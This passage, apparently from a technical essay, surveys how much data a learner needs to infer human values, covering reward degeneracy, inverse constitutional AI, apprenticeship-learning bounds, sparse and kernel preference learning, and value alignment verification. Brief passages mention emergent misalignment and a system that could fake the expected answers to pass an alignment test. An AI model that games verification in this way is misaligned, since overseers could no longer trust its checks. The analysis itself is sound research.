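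Their argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty and the "law" a list of everything that ever happens, or the initial conditions could be that list and the law could do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the events. If such near-ties made simplicity useless, it would be useless in physics, where most people think it works.

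A defender of the conjecture can answer the first objection by comparing what can be calculated from each pair. A reasonable pair gives the traveller's behaviour and also how far each of her choices falls short of her goals. A degenerate pair gives the behaviour and only a trivial account of her errors, such as that she never makes any. The reasonable pair should therefore need a longer description, just as a compressed file of two unrelated pictures has to be larger than a file of one of them. This argument assumes, however, that the account of her errors is unrelated to the shortest program for her behaviour. If that program already works by simulating her goals and her planning, adding the account makes it barely longer. Nobody has found a simple way to derive people's errors from their behaviour, which is some evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof.

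The defender has a better answer for physics than for values, because experiments can expose a wrong division into laws and initial conditions. It gives wrong predictions when an experimenter sets up new initial conditions. The traveller's behaviour can't expose a wrong pair in this way, because her policy already covers every situation she could face and all the compatible pairs agree on what she would do in each. There may also be a great many pairs of similar length, so the shortest will be the right one only if there is some reason for the right pair to be short. In physics, a plausible reason is that the world runs on simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions are. It is much less clear that people have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

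The conjecture is therefore unsettled, and so is the claim that simplicity leads a learner towards degenerate pairs. Small differences in length can also matter. A learner that weights each pair by 2^(−length) gives a pair that is 10 bits longer about a thousandth of the weight, so if the reasonable pair is the shortest, the extra length of the wrappers around the others might be enough to exclude them.

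The sign-flip result is more robust because it does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, its reversal is at most c bits longer, and those few bits depend more on the programming language than on the traveller. For example, a language with functions called "max" and "min" can describe someone who seeks the best outcome and someone who seeks the worst in the same number of letters. The regret argument above uses only R and −R, so it applies to a learner that cannot choose between her values and their reversal. Whatever the learner does, it loses at least half the gap between the best and worst policies under one of the two.

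Some reversals are also believable. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. An observer who could see whether Alice's decision procedure depended on the cards or on Bob's manner might be able to tell them apart. With a human brain, though, the observer would first need to work out which activity represents the cards.

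The learner can settle the sign for the gym-goer with one bit of information, by assuming that her choices serve her values more than they frustrate them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of assumption *normative*, because observation alone cannot justify it. A specific model of human error is also a normative assumption, but a much more detailed one. Because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many normative assumptions. A little more information excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not the many slightly altered versions of them. It is unclear how much information a learner would need to exclude all but the reasonable pairs.

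### Whether human values are short

Even when a learner has the right normative assumptions, the Occam bound is useful only if the traveller's values have a short enough description. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Natural selection left people with many separate drives, which now operate without reference to the reproductive success that produced them, and there is no reason to expect these drives to reduce to a single principle or to one another. The entry allows that the morally relevant values might still be a manageable subset.

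The human genome seems to limit how long a description of innate values can be, but the limit is far too loose to be useful in the Occam bound. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, and these have to encode everything innate in a person along with the instructions for the rest of the body. At ε = δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 83 billion answers, and compressing the genome tenfold would still leave 8 billion.

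In a stronger version of the argument, the part concerned with values is very small. According to *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the genome can hardcode only relatively simple machinery. Genes cannot easily refer to a concept such as fairness, because it forms in the brain through learning and genes cannot specify in advance where it will be. Genes can specify the brain's learning systems and their settings. If these amount to, say, a hundred simple mechanisms of 1,000 bits each, the total is 100,000 bits, and the bound falls to about 1.4 million answers.

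But this is the length of what generates values, and the values themselves also contain information from experience. The description length of the traveller's values is at most that of her innate machinery plus that of her experiences, and a lifetime of experiences may take far longer to describe than a genome. People in the Stone Age had much the same genes as people today but presumably valued different things. An AI system that knew the innate machinery and received similar experiences might arrive at typical human values, but it would still have to learn how the traveller differs from her neighbours.

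*The heritability of human values* argues against the picture of crude innate circuitry plus learning, using behaviour genetics, which studies how far differences between people follow differences in their genes. If people's values are heritable, genes influence what they come to care about. But genes could do this by adjusting how people learn, so we could not tell from heritability alone how much the genome specifies about values.

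### Compressing feedback into written principles

A more direct test is to try to write people's preferences down briefly. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, which a language model uses to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with human comparisons and searches for a constitution of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. The algorithm uses a model to suggest principles that would explain individual choices, merges near-duplicates, tests how often each remaining principle points to the response people preferred, and keeps the best.

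On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, the constitutions only matched a language model that judged without one. Such models have already learned popular tastes, so the constitutions had little to add. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label and extracted principles from 65 of the reversed comparisons. GPT-4o correctly predicted 66% of new reversed choices with these principles and 27% without them. With 324 comparisons, it predicted 61% with the principles and 34% without. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles.

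Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, with three sets of comparisons, six combinations of models and constitutions of up to 30 principles. A language model that read the principles correctly predicted 64.5% of unseen choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A majority vote among the principles scored 60.7%, down from 69.5% on the comparisons used to choose them, so part of the apparent fit was luck. After they discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones, the language model scored 65.5% and the majority vote 64.6%.

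People's own short accounts of what they want do not make such predictions more accurate. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that used the same feature weights for everyone correctly predicted 65.6% of people's choices among AI responses. Adding each person's stated priorities, or the reasons they gave, changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of these studies shows how much of the third that the models fail to predict is random error and how much is real preference that the short descriptions leave out.

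The constitutions also describe what raters chose, including their mistakes. Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring overly long responses agreed with 57% to 58% of the choices it applied to in two large datasets. Some constitutions included instructions to prefer redundant answers. The principle is equally short whether the raters valued length or mistook it for quality. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a good fit does not show that the raters used those principles.

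### Short given a language model

A constitution fits on a page, but it is written in English rather than code, so something has to interpret words like "polite" and decide what to do when politeness conflicts with accuracy. In these experiments, a language model does this. Clifford and colleagues measured how much depends on the interpreter. The language model's verdict matched the majority vote only 73% of the time with the original principles and 78% with the improved ones. When two different models judged which response a given principle favoured, they agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. The researchers conclude that accuracy is a property of the constitution and its interpreter together.

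*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of a task's complexity. The first is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task. The second, *conditional* complexity, is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a given model's parameters without counting them toward its length. The difference between the two measures how much information the model contains about the task. In one experiment, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the language model Olmo3-32B on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. The model has 32 billion parameters, which take up 512 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the description is short only if the model's parameters are not counted. The paper's tasks were mathematics, translation and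 following instructions, so the result does not show that human values have a short description, even given a model.

For prediction, the relevant length is the conditional one, because the Occam bound allows any language fixed before the answers arrive, and that language can include a trained model. For a rule that fits every answer, 4,358 bits require about 60,000 answers at ε = δ = 0.05, whereas 512 billion bits would require 7 trillion. Constitutions do not fit every answer, so only the weaker square-root bound applies. If a constitution takes 2,000 bits given the model, that bound requires about 280,000 comparisons to bring the gap between past and future accuracy below five percentage points. Findeis and colleagues used 65, so the theorem adds nothing to the evidence for their constitutions, which comes from the scores on unseen comparisons.

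Unlike outright shortness, shortness given a model depends on the model as well as on human values. Values can have a short description given a language model because it was trained on a great deal of human writing, including people's opinions about what others want and where they go wrong. This may help with the gym-goer. When a language model serves as the code, a description takes more bits the less probability the model assigns it. "She wants to exercise but lacks willpower" is a more common thought than "she hates exercise and plans for it by mistake", so the second, sign-flipped account would probably be longer. The learner would then rely on the normative assumptions of the people who wrote the training text, and the guarantee would be only as good as the model's version of those assumptions.

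## Assuming the values depend on a known list of features

A language model can shorten the description of someone's values because it already contains concepts such as politeness. A designer can instead supply the concepts by listing the features that may affect a person's reward. The learner then has to find out how much each one matters. For the traveller, the list might be fare, duration and number of changes.

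### Why it is enough to match the totals

In a *linear* reward model, the reward of a situation s is a weighted sum of k features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

The designer knows the features φ but not the weights w. If the traveller loses 0.05 units of reward for every pound she spends and 0.5 for every hour she travels, saving an hour is worth £10 to her.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this model to learn from demonstrations without having to find the weights. Suppose the traveller's bookings over a year cost £1,200, take 90 hours and involve 15 changes. Any other bookings with the same three totals have the same total reward, whatever her weights are, because the total reward is the weighted sum of those totals. Software that matches her totals therefore does as well as she does by her own reward function, even if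 it books different trains and never learns what an hour is worth to her.

For tasks that unfold in many steps, Abbeel and Ng multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99, the learner in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. A policy's value is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's average feature totals, discounted in the same way. Their algorithm searches for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the demonstrator an advantage of more than ε over every collected policy. Some random mixture of those policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's value.

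### How many demonstrations suffice

The learner has to estimate the demonstrator's feature totals from m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. They prove that the learner's policy is within ε of the demonstrator's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ).

The proof requires each estimated total to be within ε/(2√k) of the true one. The chance that a single estimate misses by more than this shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations, m, grows. The formula makes m large enough that these chances, added over all k estimates, stay below δ. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000.

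The 2026 essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses this calculation to make the strongest case for a short list of features. It argues that if people's behaviour depended on a thousand separate values, nobody could collect enough demonstrations to learn them. But evolution had to be able to adjust behaviour through small genetic changes, so it probably routed motivation through a few narrow channels. A learner would then have to find only the few quantities that pass through those channels. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a good sign, because compressing many concerns into a few signals loses information and makes people inconsistent. The essay also cites an experiment in which four components of a language model's internal activity reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training.

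The essay treats the formula as the number of demonstrations that a learner needs, whereas the theorem proves only that this number is enough. A better proof can lower it. Three years after Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a similar guarantee in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ),

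where ε′ is a third of ε if the algorithm's calculations are exact. The factor of k disappears because the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in the value is then no larger than the largest error in any single feature total, so the estimates do not have to become more precise as the list grows. This version assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know can list every feature twice, once with its sign reversed, which barely changes the logarithm. Knowing the signs has a further benefit, because the learner can sometimes do better than a poor demonstrator, while matching a poor demonstrator's totals only reproduces poor results.

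The essay also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but with γ = 0.99 the total reward can be as high as 100, so the tolerance is 0.1%. A 10% tolerance corresponds to ε = 10. The table gives the number of demonstrations that suffice in each case, with δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Tolerance | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1% | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
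| Syed and Schapire | 0.1% | 108 million | 191 million |
| Syed and Schapire | 10% | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Reducing the number of features from 1,000 to 10 cuts the older bound by a factor of 177 and the newer one by a factor of less than 2. Most of the 21 billion comes from a loose proof and a very strict tolerance.

Learners have also managed with far less data than either bound requires. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region and rewards in only a few of them. The older bound calls for about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features at 10% tolerance, but the learner performed nearly as well as the demonstrator after only a handful. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the learner could imitate each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one in which the driver tried to hit as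 many other cars as possible.

### Whether one direction is one simple feature

A reader of the essay offered further evidence from *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A language model represents text internally as thousands of numbers, and a *direction* is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers have found that one direction, or a few, can control how badly such a model behaves. The reader inferred that the model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

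Another commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* objected that the model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant". Sending an alien a text's position along that direction would not explain elephants to it, because the number is meaningful only to a system that already has the concept. Similarly, a direction for goodness shows how the model rates things on a scale it has already learned, but not how complicated that scale is.

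The first reader accepted this, but replied that the concept has to fit in the model's parameters along with everything else stored there. A model with 8 billion parameters can take up as little as 8 gigabytes, so a decent approximation of goodness needs no more than that. Like the limit from the size of the genome, this limit is far too loose to help a learner that starts from nothing.

The objection does not affect the theorems, which take the features as given and bound only the data needed to learn the weights. If a designer uses directions from a trained model as the features, the learner may have very little left to learn. But the total data needed to learn someone's values should include the data used to form those features, and the bounds omit that data.

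### Learning the weights from comparisons

When the data are comparisons, predicting the traveller's answers can be much easier than finding her weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies both tasks for a learner that knows the features. If her answers are free of error, the learner can infer from each comparison which side of a boundary her weights lie on. It can then predict a fraction 1 − ε of her answers using a number of random comparisons that grows in proportion to the number of features divided by ε.

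The same comparisons may give no information about the weights. Suppose that in every pair one train is both cheaper and faster than the other. The traveller always picks that train, whether she cares mostly about money or time. The learner can predict all her answers to such questions, but it cannot determine whether she would pay £10 to save an hour. Ge and colleagues use pairs like these to prove that no learner can recover the weights from every source of error-free comparisons, however many comparisons it sees.

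Errors can supply the missing information if the learner knows how they arise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the traveller picks a train that is £10 cheaper and an hour faster 73% of the time, its reward must be 1 unit higher than the alternative's. If she picks a train that is £20 cheaper and an hour faster 82% of the time, its reward must be 1.5 units higher. The extra £10 accounts for the extra half unit, so a pound is worth 0.05 units and an hour 0.5. Ge and colleagues prove that for Bradley–Terry and some similar models, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(k/n) for n comparisons. The comparisons must vary enough in every direction, since the learner cannot infer the value of an hour from pairs that differ only in fare.

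Errors also make prediction harder when the options are nearly tied. If two trains differ in reward by 0.01, the traveller picks the better one 50.25% of the time, and the learner would need about 108,000 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. A source of questions can contain pairs that are even closer, so no number of comparisons that grows only moderately as ε shrinks is enough for every source. This matters less for a learner that only needs low regret, because choosing the worse of two nearly tied trains loses the traveller almost no reward. Ge and colleagues also show that the difficulty goes away when the pairs are spread evenly enough that near ties are rare.

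A learner that chooses its own questions can find the weights even when the answers contain no errors to learn from. It can ask whether the traveller would pay £16 to save an hour, then £8 or £24 depending on her answer, halving the range of possible trade-offs each time. With k features there are k − 1 trade-offs to find. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, about 54 well-chosen questions locate ten weights to within a distance of 0.05, and about 9,000 locate a thousand. When the answers contain errors, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority. If there is no clear majority, the two options are nearly equal in value, so the learner has approximately found the trade-off.

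This method requires options with exactly the right mixture of features. A designer can easily invent a train that costs £16 more and arrives an hour earlier. But if the features are thousands of numbers inside a language model, the designer has to find a written answer that produces the chosen numbers, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult.

### When only a few features matter

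For random comparisons, the essay's concern about long lists is justified. With d features and n comparisons, the best possible method has a squared error of order d/n in the reward differences it estimates, so the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show how much a learner gains if only k of the d features have any weight, a condition called *sparsity*. The smallest achievable error falls to the order of

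(k/n) · ln(d/k).

If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k · ln(d/k) is about 46. Ignoring constant factors, the learner then needs about 46 comparisons for every 1,000 it would have needed before, even if it isn't given the 10 relevant features in advance. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000, but as with a finite reward class, the number of comparisons needed depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 54.

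Trying every set of ten features would take far too long. A practical learner fits all d weights and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove that the error of this method shrinks at close to the best possible rate if the relevant features are not too strongly correlated with one another or with the rest. Without that condition, they guarantee only that the error shrinks in proportion to √(k · ln d / n).

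In simulations with 100 features, the penalised learner outperformed an ordinary one by the widest margin when few features mattered and comparisons were scarce. Yao and colleagues then trained reward models on two collections of human preferences, rm-static and SHP. When they trained only the last layer of the language model Llama-3.2-1B, which combines 2,048 features, the penalty raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. When they trained every layer of this model and a smaller one on rm-static, the gain was 0.9%.

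With 800 comparisons from rm-static, the penalised learner gave weight to about 4.5% of the 2,048 features, or roughly 90. With 3,200 comparisons, it used 7.5%, or roughly 150. The number depends on the penalty, which Yao and colleagues reduced as the data grew, so it doesn't measure how many features people care about. They compared the penalised learner with one that had no penalty, so some of the gain may come from keeping the weights small, which often helps when data are scarce, whether or not people's preferences are sparse.

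### When people share features but weigh them differently

A designer can also save data by learning from many people together. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that everyone's reward depends on the same k combinations of d original features, where k is much smaller than d. They also assume that people differ only in how they weight these combinations. For example, "comfort" might combine seat width, noise and crowding in the same way for every traveller, while some travellers care about comfort much more than others.

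With 1,000 travellers and 1,000 original features, learning each person's weights separately means estimating a million numbers. If everyone shares the same ten combinations of features, the learner has to estimate 10,000 numbers to define the combinations and 10,000 personal weights, or 20 numbers per person. *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) obtains a similar reduction for a single reward function by treating it as a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action.

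Park and colleagues prove that pooling everyone's comparisons reduces the data needed, provided that people's weights are diverse enough for the learner to identify every combination. If none of the travellers cares about comfort, the learner cannot tell from their choices how seat width and noise combine to produce it. Once the learner knows the combinations, it needs little data to learn a new person's values. *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalising language models, keeps the combinations fixed and uses a few comparisons to fit only the new user's weights.

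Even perfect data would not uniquely determine the shared features. A learner could replace "speed" and "comfort" with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and predict the same choices. The reward functions are still identifiable, but any meaning a designer sees in a particular learned feature may be an accident of the fitting process.

The allowed range of weights also matters. *LoRe* requires positive weights, so a single feature cannot represent two people who want opposite things. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) created artificial users with conflicting tastes and fitted one shared feature. *LoRe* predicted 51% of the users' choices, about the same as guessing, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. But on two datasets of real preferences, personal weights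 did not reliably improve accuracy, so it is unclear how many features people use and how much they differ.

### Checking a system's values with a few questions

A known list of features also makes it easier to check what an existing AI system values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare such a check to a driving test in *Value Alignment Verification*. They count a system as aligned with a person if everything it might choose to do is optimal under the person's reward function. They assume that the system maximises a reward function of its own, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same k features.

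Under these assumptions, the tester can find all the system's weights by asking for its rewards in at most k situations. If the traveller's software reports how it scores three trains with suitably different fares, durations and numbers of changes, the tester has three equations for three unknown weights. These weights can differ from the traveller's, as long as they rank her best option above the alternatives in every situation. Each comparison the tester has to check is an inequality, and most of the inequalities follow from a few others, so the tester can work out a short list once and use it on any number of systems.

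If the system can only say which of two courses of action it prefers, each answer checks one inequality. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions: whether it prefers reaching the goal to taking more steps on land, and whether it prefers land to water.

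People usually can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from answers to comparisons. In a driving simulator, they collected 100 preferences from a simulated person and removed the redundant ones. One resulting test classified every system correctly with only six questions. In a small pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was right 72% of the time.

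The short test depends heavily on the assumption that the person and the system use the same features. If the software also favours companies that pay it a commission, and the test includes no trains from those companies, the software can pass and still book the wrong trains. The test also requires the system's answers to come from the same reward function as its actions, so a system that gave the expected answers just to pass would defeat it. Watching what the system does is not enough for an exact check, because a system that chooses well once may choose differently when the same situation recurs.

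### When features interact

A weighted sum assumes that each feature makes the same difference in every situation. The philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked this assumption in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Philosophers often test whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor, and then apply the result to other cases. Kagan argued that this inference fails because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. For example, killing someone usually seems much worse than letting them die. But if the person is attacking you and you can survive only if they die, killing them may be no worse than letting them die.

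No weights on the two separate features can represent this judgment. Let x be 1 if the agent kills and 0 if the agent lets someone die, and let y be 1 in cases of self-defence and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of x and y changes by the same amount when x goes from 0 to 1, whatever y is. The usual reply is to add the product xy as a third feature. The reward function

R = −x + xy

gives killing a reward of −1 in ordinary cases and 0 in self-defence. It is still a weighted sum, so the theorems apply. Brown and colleagues make a similar point when they note that the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the situation. Abbeel and Ng observe that with a separate feature for every action in every situation, a linear model can represent any reward function at all.

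The reply answers Kagan's objection, but the longer list requires more data. Ten features have 45 pairwise products, which makes 55 features in total. If self-defence excuses killing only when the threat is serious, the list also needs products of three features, which brings the total to 175. With random comparisons, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of features, so adding just the pairwise products multiplies it by 5.5. For 1,000 original features, pairwise products raise the total to 500,500 and multiply the data needed by about 500.

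Demonstrations seem to fare better, because Syed and Schapire's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. At 10% tolerance, going from 10 features to 55 raises the bound from about 11,000 demonstrations to 14,000. But their theorem also limits the total size of the weights to 1, and interactions often need larger weights. The weights on x and xy above have a total size of 2, so the designer has to halve both, which also halves every difference in reward. The learner then needs twice the precision to tell the same actions apart, which takes four times as many demonstrations.

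A model with twenty yes-or-no features, all their products and a constant has as many weights as there are combinations of answers, so the assumption no longer rules anything out. A designer who wants a useful guarantee must assume that most interactions have no effect. If only 20 of the 500,500 features and products matter, k · ln(d/k) is about 200, and a sparse learner could learn from a modest number of comparisons. Those comparisons must still include the right cases, because a learner that has only seen judgments about killing outside self-defence cannot discover that self-defence changes them.

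## Assuming similar outcomes have similar value

Adding a weight for every interaction between features soon produces too many weights to learn. A different assumption lets features interact in any way, as long as small changes to an option change its reward only slightly. The learner can then use an answer about one train to learn something about every similar train.

### Covering the options with a grid

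Suppose d features describe each option, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the distance between two options be their largest difference on any feature. A reward function r is *Lipschitz* with constant L if, for every pair of options x and y,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

With L = 1, if two trains differ by at most a tenth of the scale in both fare and duration, their rewards differ by at most 0.1.

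The learner can cut each scale into intervals of length ε/L, which divides the options into (L/ε)^d small cubes, and ask the traveller to rate one train in each. Every other train shares a cube with a rated one, so the learner can predict its reward to within ε. This bound holds for every train, whereas a PAC guarantee limits only how often the learner errs. The learner therefore can't overrate any train by more than ε, and booking the one with the highest predicted reward loses at most 2ε compared with the best train.

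The method's weakness is that the number of ratings it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. With ε = 0.1 and L = 1, two features require 100 ratings and twenty features require 10^20, which would take about 3 trillion years at one per second. Asking about the train at the centre of each cube allows cubes twice as wide, but twenty features still require 5^20 ratings, or about 95 trillion.

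No other method can do better in the worst case. If the learner asks fewer than 5^20 questions, at least one of these wider cubes contains no rated train. The traveller's reward might be 0 outside that cube and rise to 0.1 at its centre, or it might fall to −0.1 there. Both functions are Lipschitz with L = 1 and fit all her answers, so any prediction for the centre is wrong by at least 0.1 under one of them.

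The traveller may find it easier to compare trains than to rate them. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that uses only comparisons. If train A beats X 60% of the time and B beats Y 70% of the time, the learner cannot tell whether B is better than A, because Y may be worse than X. The method therefore compares everything in a round with the same reference train. It discards a cube when the results and the smoothness assumption together rule out a best train inside it. It then divides the remaining cubes into smaller ones and picks a better reference train for the next round.

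After T comparisons, the average regret per comparison is roughly T^(−1/(z+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where z measures how widely the nearly best options are spread. If the reward falls steadily in every direction from a single best train, z is 0. If the traveller is indifferent to 18 of the 20 features, nearly best trains exist at every setting of those 18, and z is 18. By this formula, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 100 comparisons in the first case and 10^20 in the second. The constants also matter, since halving a cube along each of 20 features produces about a million smaller cubes.

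The learner also has to know how steeply the traveller's choice probabilities respond to differences in reward. Sharma and colleagues warn that a learner that underestimates this may discard the cube that contains the best train.

### Stronger smoothness

A Lipschitz function can have a sharp corner anywhere. If the learner assumes that the slope also changes gradually, it can follow trends from one region into the next and needs fewer answers. Kernel methods express such assumptions using a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two options are. The learner assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of similarities to various options, with a limit on the function's overall size. Gaussian-process methods use the kernel to model how strongly the rewards of two options are correlated, which also lets the learner calculate how uncertain it is about each option.

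Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove a bound for learning from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Their learner repeatedly asks about the pair of options whose comparison is most uncertain, and at the end of each round it discards options that are almost certainly not the best. Total regret after T comparisons is of the order of

√(Γ(T) × T),

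ignoring logarithms, where Γ(T), the *maximum information gain*, measures how much T answers could reveal about a function of the assumed smoothness. For a common family called Matérn kernels, a parameter ν sets the smoothness and corresponds roughly to how many times the function can be differentiated. The learner then finds an option that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε after about (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) comparisons. The table gives this number for ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

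| Smoothness ν | 2 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 2.5 | 630 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 130 | 1,000 |

Even when the reward function is very smooth, the omitted factors can make the bound grow rapidly with the number of features. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses comparisons to tune a wearable robot and gives a regret bound of this type in which Γ(T) becomes (log T)^(d+1). With a million comparisons, that factor is about 2,600 for two features, so the bound is useful, but about 10^24 for 20 features, so the bound guarantees nothing.

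A better algorithm would not reduce regret much. Ma and Scarlett (2026) prove in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* that for almost any continuous kernel, even a learner that receives noisy ratings must have regret close to √(Γ(T) × T) in some cases. Kayal and colleagues' bound has the same form, so learning from comparisons leads to little more regret than learning from ratings. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) reach a similar conclusion for reward classes in general in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*.

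Earlier bounds for comparisons were much worse because they included a factor that exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5. The factor reflects how little a learner finds out from comparing two options when one is much better, since the answer is almost always the same. Kayal and colleagues avoid it by gradually restricting the questions to closely matched options.

### Recovering continuous preferences from choices

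Economists have studied what a learner can find out without choosing a kernel. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert imagine that Alice offers Bob a growing series of choices between two options. She *recovers* his preferences if, as the series grows, the rankings she fits to his choices converge to his true ranking. This means that whenever Bob strictly prefers x to y, her rankings eventually place x and options close to it above y and options close to it. Recovery concerns the limit, and Alice may not know how many choices are enough.

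The basic assumption Chambers and colleagues make is that preferences are continuous, meaning that if Bob strictly prefers x to y, he also prefers anything close enough to x over anything close enough to y. They note that without this assumption, no finite amount of data supports any meaningful inference.

Continuity alone is too weak to rule out large errors on options Alice hasn't asked about. Suppose options lie on a scale from 0 to 1, Bob always prefers the higher one, and Alice has asked only about options above 0.01. A continuous reward function that starts at 1, drops to 0 just before 0.01 and then climbs to 1 at the top of the scale fits all his answers, but it gives the worst option the same reward as the best. If Alice asks about lower options, a function with an earlier drop still fits, so she may never correct the mistake at 0.

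Alice can exclude such functions if she knows that Bob's preferences are *monotone*, meaning that he prefers having more of every good. Chambers and colleagues prove that she can then recover his preferences, given a weak consistency condition and questions that eventually cover the whole range of options. She can do this even if Bob makes mistakes, by picking the ranking that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Her only assumption about how he chooses is that he is more likely to choose what he prefers.

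Recovering a reward function takes more than recovering a ranking. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, give an example in which every reward function in a series ranks the options correctly, but the differences between rewards shrink towards zero, so that in the limit Bob appears indifferent between all the options. One remedy is to fix the scale by matching each bundle of goods to one that Bob likes equally and that contains the same amount of every good. If Bob likes four apples and one orange as much as two of each, their value is 2.

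When all the possible reward functions share a Lipschitz constant, Chambers and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after n random choices is at most

C · (K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/d),

where C and K are constants. V is the largest number of comparisons for which the class can fit every possible pattern of answers, and the bound is useful only if V is finite. Because of the exponent 1/d, halving the bound takes 4^d times as many choices. That is 16 times as many for two goods and about a trillion times as many for twenty. The theorem also requires the chance of a mistake to stay clearly below one half, which the Bradley–Terry model violates when two options are nearly tied.

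### Similar by what measure

All these guarantees take the measure of similarity as given. Suppose two trains arrive a minute apart, and only the earlier one meets the last ferry. If the learner measures similarity in minutes, the traveller's reward jumps between them. If the measure includes whether she gets home that night, the trains are far apart, so the difference in reward is no longer a jump. A designer could even define the distance between two options as the difference in their rewards. Every reward function would then be Lipschitz with L = 1, but the designer would have to know the rewards already. The assumption is informative only if the measure doesn't come from the rewards themselves.

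People's judgments could supply the measure of similarity. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, predicted that an AI system would learn people's values faster and more safely if its judgments of similarity matched theirs. A robot penalized for stealing sweets should learn to avoid other kinds of theft without having to try them.

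Their theory uses Gaussian-process regression, in which the learner estimates the value of a new action from the values of similar ones. Suppose it has seen two actions with values y₁ and y₂. If their similarity to each other is p, and the new action's similarity to each of them is g, the prediction is

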